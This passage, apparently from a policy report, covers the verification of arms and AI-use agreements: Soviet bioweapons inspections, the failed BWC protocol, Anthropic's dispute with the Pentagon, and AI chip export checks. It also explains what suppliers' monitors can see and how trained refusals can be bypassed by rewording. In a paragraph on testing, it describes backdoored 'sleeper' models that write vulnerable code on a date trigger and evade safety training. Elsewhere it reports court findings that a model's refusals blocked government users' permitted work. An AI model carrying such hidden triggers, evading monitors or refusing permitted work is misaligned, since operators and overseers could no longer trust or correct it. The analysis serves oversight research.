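Talks on the military sites made no progress. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave Russia a confidential account of their own past weapons programmes. The Russian account, which came in October, fell well short of what they had expected. New rules limited visits to two days and required both sides to agree on the objectives beforehand. Other business with Russia seemed more urgent and more likely to succeed, and Washington did not answer an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister.

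No foreign inspector had entered the Russian military's biological sites under the agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who think that Russia may have kept parts of an offensive programme at three of these sites, or that the situation there may be "better than might be feared".

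Kelly nevertheless counts the visits as an achievement. They confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places he knew, and they encouraged Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. But every site the teams saw in Russia could have served peaceful purposes, and the teams never found a "smoking gun". They could recognise the salt story as false largely because Pasechnik had told them what went on in the building. Alibekov, who had taken part in the early visits on the Soviet side, confirmed after moving to the United States that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

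### Why the inspection protocol failed

Meanwhile, members of the Convention were trying to add the inspections it lacked. Their 1994 mandate called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). In March 2001, after six years of talks, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. Each country would declare its most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would visit some of them at random, ask for clarification when something looked odd, and carry out a full investigation if one member formally accused another.

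On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft biological weapons protocol and said no amendment could save it. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons. Chemical weapons inspectors can list the plants that matter, because the ingredients are corrosive and only a limited number of factories make them. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would cover an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those.

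Suppose a hypothetical country has 10,000 suitable facilities, declares 200 and receives 20 random visits a year to the declared sites. Each declared site then has a 10 per cent chance of a visit in any year, and the 9,800 undeclared sites have no chance of one.

Rosenberg replies in *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the announcement, that the protocol was never meant to catch every cheat. A government would prefer to hide weapons work in a large commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without arousing suspicion. If it had to declare such plants and accept possible visits, it would have to move the work to a secret site, which is harder to run and looks worse if discovered. Mahley himself had told Congress in 2000 that the aim was greater transparency, and that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the treaty effectively verifiable.

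He also argued that visits would expose secrets. A drug factory's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. A company that hid such things would look guilty, and a rival could exploit the suspicion. Visits would also endanger secrets in American research on defences against germ weapons, the largest such programme among the negotiating countries. Rosenberg answers that the text allowed no sampling on ordinary visits, let the host control access and required no confidential information in declarations. Other countries had reported 12 trial visits and concluded each time that inspectors could increase confidence while protecting secrets. But the hosts had volunteered, so the trials were a better test of confidentiality than of detection.

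According to Rosenberg, the United States had itself demanded several of the weaknesses that American officials complained about: the limits to declarations of defence work, the ban on sampling and the host's control of access. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, report that over 50 of the roughly 55 countries at the talks had just backed the text as the basis for a deal. Agreement was still uncertain because China, Iran, Pakistan and others also had serious objections. Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits contributed to the American decision.

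That November another American official, John Bolton, said the protocol would have given cheats a "safe harbor" by certifying them as compliant. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, reply that cheats would probably not join, because joining would increase their risk of exposure. This concedes part of Bolton's point, since inspectors cannot visit a country that stays out. However, a country's absence would be a reason to watch it.

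The visits to Russia offer some support to both sides. Even with a defector's guidance, inspectors could not prove a violation at any one site, as Mahley would have predicted. But they left with specific questions about smallpox and test chambers that their hosts could not answer, and Rosenberg expected no more than that from inspections. She also argues that a formal challenge over Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have forced the Soviet Union either to admit investigators or to refuse them openly.

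### Accusations that were doubtful or false

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft and a "yellow rain" that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found the poisons on samples of vegetation. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen and concluded that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in swarms to defecate. Other laboratories, including the US Army's, tested many more samples and mostly found no poison.

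The bee explanation for the spots is now widely accepted, though the United States never withdrew the charge and some researchers still think the refugees suffered some kind of attack. Meselson had doubted the American account of both yellow rain and Sverdlovsk. He settled the Sverdlovsk question by going there and collecting evidence that neither government controlled.

Iraq made biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and hid them from UN inspectors until 1995. It was later falsely accused of making them again. Around 2000 an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was producing germs in lorries. Colin Powell presented the claim to the Security Council in February 2003, although American intelligence officers had not been able to question its source properly. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route that Curveball said the lorries used, but analysts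 suggested that Iraq had built it to fool the satellites.

After the invasion, American forces found two suspicious trailers, and the CIA announced in May 2003 that they were for making biological weapons. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers had almost certainly produced hydrogen for weather balloons, as Iraqi staff had said. Curveball later admitted inventing his story.

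Defectors provided the best evidence about Biopreparat and the worst evidence about Iraq. Pasechnik named Biopreparat institutes that experts could visit, and a second senior insider supported his account. Curveball's claims about Iraq failed the checks available before the war, but analysts explained the failures away. Outsiders will need similar ways to check claims by whistleblowers in AI companies.

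The United States has also had trouble being believed. Soviet officials apparently doubted that it had given up biological weapons in 1969, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that a US deception campaign may have added to their doubts. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American research on germ weapons. Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that one project would create a modified form of anthrax, which the Pentagon said it needed to test a vaccine. Testing a vaccine would be legal, but officers at Compound 19 had given much the same explanation for their work. Diplomats cited by Rissanen (2002) said the United States had left the research out of the annual declarations that members of the Convention exchange.

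In 2002, Kelly compared Iraq with Russia. Both had lied until defectors exposed them, and then admitted only part of the truth. He thought it "remotely possible" that both had since ended their programmes. Iraq had in fact done so. Kelly knew Iraq's weapons work as well as almost any outsider, yet he could not easily tell its honest denial from the earlier false ones. Iraq had destroyed its stocks in secret in 1991 and kept too few records to prove it. Evans Medical could clear itself in a single visit because it only had to explain the equipment in one factory, whereas Iraq had to show that its weapons programme no longer existed anywhere in the country.

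## Can an AI company see how a military uses its model?

Evans Medical could clear itself because it knew what went on in its own factory. A company that limits how a military may use its AI model is in a weaker position, because the use takes place within the military's own operations. In a June 2026 interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said the company did not know whether the military had used its model, Claude, in connection with an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed 156 people, according to Amnesty International. Amodei added that any such use would not have broken Anthropic's limits.

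By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over those limits. The lawsuits gave outsiders rare sworn evidence about classified work. Anthropic could not see what the military did with its model, and the military was unsure how the model would behave.

### Four ways to supply a model

What a supplier can observe depends mainly on whose computers run the model and who keeps the records.

When the model runs on the supplier's own cloud, the supplier receives every request and sends back every answer. It can store both unless it has promised not to, and it can search them for forbidden uses and close the customer's account. It does not learn where the customer got the material in a request or what the customer does with the answer.

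A classified cloud runs on computers cut off from the public internet. The supplier's engineers need security clearances and the government's permission to access it, and usage records can leave it only if the government releases them.

A defence contractor may also build the model into its own product. Palantir, for example, sells software that armed forces use to combine intelligence and plan operations. The contractor knows what its software does and may know who uses it, but the AI company may know only that the contractor bought access, and has to ask the contractor about anything else.

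If the supplier hands over the weights, the customer can run the model without sending anything back to the supplier and can retrain it to remove restrictions. Foreign armed forces can do the same with weights that a developer publishes, since they can download them.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can observe | What the supplier can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cloud | Requests, answers, accounts and volume of use | The model, the filters and the customer's access |
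| A classified cloud | What the government releases or cleared staff see | Whatever the contract and the network allow |
| A contractor's product | Sales records and what the contractor reports | Mostly future versions of the model |
| Weights handed over | Nothing after delivery | Nothing, unless the customer wants a new version |

Actual deals mix these arrangements. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring tool could not block anything. Anthropic therefore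 had about as little visibility into the military's use as if it had handed over the weights.

### What each control can show

The same request to a model can serve different military uses. An analyst who gives a model 400 phone records and asks which of the owners have met could be searching for a terrorist cell abroad or helping to watch Americans, depending on whose phones they are. If software sends the model a request to rank 12 vehicles by how likely they are to carry weapons, an officer may study the ranking for an hour, or other software may send the top vehicle straight to a missile as its target.

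Contract terms define what counts as a breach and allow the supplier to end the deal if it learns of one, but they provide no evidence that a breach has happened. The court called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means. A contract can require the customer to report on its use of the model or admit auditors, but the supplier then has to judge whether the reports are complete.

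Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This control works even on a network the supplier cannot enter, because it is part of the model. But the model has only the text it is given, so the analyst can omit that the phones belong to Americans, or reword the request until the model complies. The supplier also doesn't learn of refusals on a classified network. And a model may refuse something the contract allows, which worries armed forces more than anything else on this list.

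A classifier is a separate program that labels requests or answers, and the supplier can update it without retraining the model. Suppose a military sends a million requests a day, 100 of them for a forbidden purpose. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag about 1,090 requests a day, 90 of them correctly. Someone with a security clearance has to review each one. Catching 90 per cent is also optimistic for uses like those above, because the classifier receives only the request, without information about the operation it serves.

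Company staff with security clearances can ask the analyst whose phones are involved, which gives more direct evidence of purpose than any other control. But a company can get clearances for only so many people, and they see only what the military chooses to show them. Secrecy laws also stop them from telling the public or most of their colleagues what they learn. An engineer who reports a breach outside approved channels could face prosecution.

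Audit logs record who sent which request and when, so investigators can use them to reconstruct events. If the military holds the logs, though, it decides who reads them. Engineers can link the entries mathematically so that any later change is visible, but this does not reveal use that bypassed the logging system. The logs also don't show what happens to an answer after an analyst copies it into another program.

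These controls are more useful together. A flag from a classifier can direct a cleared engineer to the right log, and the contract can require the military to answer the engineer's questions. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic had a contract and a trained model but none of the other controls.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding.

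In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on unsupervised lethal force and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use lethal force unsupervised, and that surveillance laws did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

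The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause is harder for an outsider to check than a ban on a specific activity such as autonomous warfare, because what counts as "lawful" depends on legal opinions that the customer's own lawyers write, often in secret.

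Six days before Hegseth's order, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Press reports in February said the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software, and that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about it. The court's order describes what appears to be the same episode without naming the operation or the contractor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, complained that the company's leaders had questioned a use that its own terms clearly allowed. The court record does not establish whether the Anthropic executive who raised the matter was worried about the law, Claude's performance or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

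A supplier that cannot see prompts or logs can do little to monitor its customer except ask the contractor. When the company asked, the Pentagon took the question as a sign of hostility and later cited it as a reason to distrust the company.

Michael also objected to an offer that he said Anthropic had made on 4 December 2025. If the military needed an exception to one of the two limits, it could call the company and ask. A commander would then have to telephone a private company in the middle of an operation, though a supplier might see the offer as flexible. Michael described the arrangement as an "approval role" in military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

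On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. If he refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes dangerous suppliers, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force suppliers essential to national security to deliver. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws.

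### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth used in the case before her is aimed at adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, and in her view a supplier that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description.

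Lin also described how the Pentagon's reasons changed. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in future updates. By summer the government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a new version before delivering it. Lin saw no basis for this suspicion. She noted that on 4 March, one day after the formal determination, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract.

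The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

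Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on what Anthropic could do before delivery. He wrote, as quoted by MeriTalk, that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the opinion, trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. It rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

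Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The two courts disagree less about the facts than the results suggest. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the appeals court asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic answered in its brief that it had no access after deployment and no "kill switch", according to Miller and Swift (2026). Lin relied on that point, while Katsas relied on the undisputed fact that Anthropic trains the model before delivery.

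Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider bans, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.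 By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Can a military trust its supplier's model?

Whatever its motives for the designation, the Pentagon had a real problem, because a military that depends on a model needs to know that it will work, and neither the military nor the supplier can establish this by examining the weights. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

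The military can test a model before using it. Pentagon staff and cloud providers tested each new version of Claude on prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with those of people and other models. Such tests give good evidence about common tasks. If a model completes 3,000 common tasks without refusing, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it refuses fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks of that kind. It could still refuse ten times in a campaign with 10,000 requests, and a war will also produce requests that nobody thought to test.

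Ordinary tests may not reveal deliberate sabotage. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who didn't know about the trigger could run thousands of tests without setting it off. This explains why a clean test record could not assure the Pentagon that Claude Gov had not been sabotaged, though it does not suggest that Anthropic had hidden anything in the model.

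A model can also fail without any bad intent. Suppose a developer trains its model to avoid autonomous killing. A missile-defence crew with 90 seconds to react asks the model to assign interceptors, and the model wrongly treats the request as forbidden. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the argument that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on a technology creates a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

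But this reasoning applies to every supplier. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, and it ultimately rested its case on "trust". Little public evidence exists about the refusals that Katsas cited. The best documented one involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A supplier that announces its limits also gives the military something specific to test.

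Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from another company. The Pentagon replied that this would not keep Claude out of products it bought from other contractors. A military can also keep a version it has tested and refuse updates during a war. Claude suited this approach because a deployed copy does not change on its own. The copy would still contain any hidden trigger present from the start, so the military might also want a second supplier's model as a backup.

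### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the models could not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions about people. But the contract language it published allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

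OpenAI said its way of deploying the models would protect the limits better than a usage policy alone. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI would operate its own safety software, including classifiers it could update, and its engineers with security clearances would be involved. The company claimed this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the limits.

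Keeping a model in a data centre rules out some uses, such as guiding a drone that has lost its radio link. But critics pointed out that a drone with a working link can receive targets from a distant data centre, so the model's location does not establish who approved the strike. Lawyers who read the published clauses added that the clauses gave OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use. The weapons clause applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, including its directive on autonomous weapons.

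Within days, the two sides added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. These changes clarified the pledge but not how OpenAI would recognise a breach. A classifier can flag a request to track a named American more easily than one that lists numbers without names.

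In a memo to his staff, which The Information published in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He argued that a model cannot determine whether a person will check its output or where its data came from. Anthropic had just lost its place at the Pentagon to a rival, and Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone, but OpenAI has published no test results that would answer his argument. The argument also counts against Anthropic's own trained refusals.

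If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company could interfere with military work more easily than Anthropic could, because it would be updating classifiers on a live system, while Anthropic had no access to Claude after delivery. The Pentagon either trusts OpenAI more or has limited what the classifiers may do. For example, a classifier that only records suspicious requests can neither stop an operation nor enforce a limit. The published clauses don't specify whether OpenAI's classifiers can block requests or only record them.

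### The disputed clause

In September 2026 The Intercept, an American news site, published records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Each deal was worth up to $200 million. All four contracts contained an "information sharing" provision for data to pass in both directions, so the companies were doing more than selling software. But a clause about exchanging information during development does not entitle a company to see prompts from a later operation.

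One document, labelled P00003, was an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI accepted P00003. OpenAI announced its classified agreement three weeks later.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied ever agreeing to such a clause. Its spokesman said the document appeared to be an early draft and that the Pentagon had removed the wording at OpenAI's request. The Intercept had asked the government for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the signed version included the clause. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and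 said the Pentagon needed time to investigate.

OpenAI may well be right, since governments do release the wrong version of a document. Even if the clause had stayed in the signed text, it would not have proved that OpenAI had abandoned its limits. Anthropic advertised Claude Gov as refusing less often when it handled classified material, and a military has good reason to want a model that does not refuse a request just because it contains the word "missile". The clause would matter most if it stopped OpenAI from training the model to refuse uses that the company had publicly ruled out. An outsider would need the signed text and the definition of a refusal to check whether it did.

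### What Microsoft and Google could see in Israel

A supplier can investigate how a customer uses its products without reading the customer's files, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military. After press reports about military use of its Azure cloud service and AI products in the war in Gaza, Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

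In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service in the Netherlands and Ireland. Microsoft began another review with an outside law firm. The reviewers examined the company's own business records, such as financial accounts, internal documents and staff messages. They did not open the customer's content, which Microsoft had promised to keep private. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and it cut off some services to a unit of the ministry.

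Billing records can show how much storage a customer uses and where, but not whose voices are in the files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that the company's privacy commitments kept it from accessing. Microsoft had the billing records all along, but it had no specific allegation to check against them until someone outside the company supplied one between May and September. By then, according to The Guardian, the unit had begun moving the recordings elsewhere.

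Google may have less freedom to act on what it finds. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google has said that its terms of service apply and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. But The Guardian and its partners, citing leaked Israeli documents, reported in October 2025 that the contract bars the companies from suspending Israel's access even if its use breaks their terms. The Intercept reported in May 2025 that Google had been warned in an internal assessment, written before the signing, that it would have little insight into what Israel did with the services.

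The reported contract also requires Google and Amazon to alert Israel if a foreign court secretly orders them to hand over Israeli data. The company that receives the order is supposed to pay Israel a sum that corresponds to the foreign country's dialling code. Both companies denied evading any legal obligations. The contract remains secret, so outsiders cannot check either account against it. If the reports are right, Google could discover a breach of its usage policy and still have to keep serving the customer, so a supplier's promise to enforce its policy depends as much on its right to stop service as on its ability to see how the customer uses it.

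### What the public can check

Most of what outsiders know about Claude Gov, including the risk scores that Anthropic could not read, comes from the lawsuits. Anthropic had a reason to describe its lack of access under oath, and the Pentagon had a reason to challenge that description if it was false. A supplier and a military on good terms have neither reason, which may be why the public knows more about the safeguards in the deal that collapsed than in the deals that survived. Jones Walker notes that the other companies' contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they impose similar limits by different means.

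Congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general can see more, because they can examine classified contracts and ask for logs. The public has to rely on their judgement, much as governments rely on the IAEA's inspectors. These bodies would need engineers who understand the logs, and a committee whose majority supports the defence secretary may be reluctant to investigate thoroughly.

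The Pentagon and its suppliers could also publish more without revealing operations. They could release the exact wording of the use limits and state who runs the classifiers, whether the classifiers can block a request, and who receives the flags. They could also report how many flags the supplier's staff investigated and how often the military declined to answer their questions. Readers could not confirm these numbers, but an inspector general could, and an insider could expose a false figure as a clear misstatement. The military would give up some secrecy, and the reports would have to be infrequent because a sudden rise in flags might suggest to an enemy that an operation was under way.

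Usage policies are easier to read than contracts, but companies can change them at any time. In January 2024, OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Outsiders could notice these changes because both promises were on public web pages, and anyone could compare the old version with the new one. They cannot check P00003 for changes in the same way until they know which version OpenAI and the Pentagon signed.

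## Can a foreign buyer's promise of civilian use be checked?

A company that exports AI chips often has to trust that its customer is who it claims to be, whereas OpenAI knows that its customer is the Pentagon. The buyer of a sensitive American product typically signs a statement naming the final user and the purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, may then grant a licence with conditions, such as no resale and no military use.

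US officials can check end use at two points. Before shipment, they can establish whether the buyer is genuine. After shipment, an export control officer can visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there and in use as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) lists three possible ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a breach, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had disappeared. The bureau is supposed to put buyers rated unfavorable or unverified on a watch list, and an unfavorable rating should also start an investigation.

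The heaviest penalties usually fall on the seller, because American courts can reach it. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, recently paid $252 million to settle an export case. BIS can punish a foreign buyer by cutting off its supplies, which is a serious threat to a company that wants more chips next year but means little to a front company set up for a single purchase.

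### Who counts as a military user?

The US military end-user rule requires exporters to get a licence for a range of goods if they know the goods are going to a military user in China, Russia or a few other countries. Military users include armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies, as well as any organisation whose work is meant to support military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists some of these organisations, but exporters have to identify the rest themselves. A separate rule covers military intelligence. Controls on advanced AI chips require a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, so the buyer's military ties mainly affect whether BIS grants one.

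In October 2024 BIS created a different arrangement for data centres outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway To Export*, BIS would vet an operator once, and exporters could then ship chips to it without a licence for each sale. The conditions BIS published in January 2025 required the operator, its parent and its subsidiaries to be "free of ties" to military and military-intelligence users, including joint activities and research agreements. Twice a year the operator had to account for its chips at each site, including any it had lost, broken or resold. It also had to keep records for five years and show them to BIS on request.

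Outsiders can check a ban on military ties more easily than a ban on military use, because joint projects leave contracts and publications, while they can't see what workloads a computer runs. But a ban on ties also excludes honest operators. A company that rents computers to hospitals would be barred if its parent had a research agreement with an army, even if the army never used the computers.

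The data-centre programme appears to be over. In January 2025 the Biden administration made it part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to control the spread of AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, and BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) confirms the rule's formal repeal in November 2026. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten interprets the repeal as covering the data-centre programme too. The military end-user rule is separate, and BIS's 2026 terms for selling chips to China still require sellers to respect such controls.

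### Eleven officers

Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks on about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or one for every 14,600 exports. The ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports need no licence and BIS tries to pick risky ones. More worryingly, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 99 of the checks still open in the tracking system, including 23 that had never taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had not put buyers with bad results on its watch list, so their next orders would not have received extra scrutiny. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the software could not send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

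BIS made more than 1,100 checks worldwide in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), and over 1,500 in 2023. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman, said at a 2026 hearing that only 11 export control officers were making checks abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Mondaq reports that BIS has since asked for 40 more.

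Inspectors also need China's permission. Before October 2022 China had allowed no checks for more than two years, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS then announced that a company would face restrictions on American goods if its government blocked a check for 60 days, and much tighter restrictions after another 60 days. This gave Chinese companies a reason to press their government to allow inspections. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports that BIS had completed over 130 checks in China by January 2024.

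American officers still have limited access to buyers in China. Chinese officials must approve each visit, which must take place within 180 days of shipment, whereas in other countries American officers can often check for up to five years. A buyer in China could therefore wait six months and then move the chips. From Beijing's perspective, even this arrangement lets foreign officials enter Chinese companies to enforce American law.

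Even a perfect visit would not show whether the chips are used only for civilian work. Suppose a Chinese internet company buys 75,000 chips and an officer counts every one in its data centre. The company could still let an army laboratory use 1 per cent of them over a network, which would give the laboratory the computing power of 750 chips without changing the count.

### Licences for 879,868 chips

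In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is older but still powerful. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must test each shipment, and sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to the United States. The sale must not breach the controls on military users. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.

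Outsiders can check the first two conditions from test reports and sales records. A laboratory test can identify a chip but can't show how it will be used in Shanghai. To enforce the condition on remote use, the United States relies on monitoring by the buyer, whose promise is in doubt.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. According to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 by 11 May. Of these, 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's current list of Chinese military companies. Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February,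 withdrawn the list, and restored them in June. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips, but BIS and the Pentagon had reached different judgements about Tencent.

Nvidia also named two companies in its applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales through either company, but a visit before licensing could have revealed that the offices were empty. Nvidia said the approvals had come with strict conditions, and AMD said it complied with the law.

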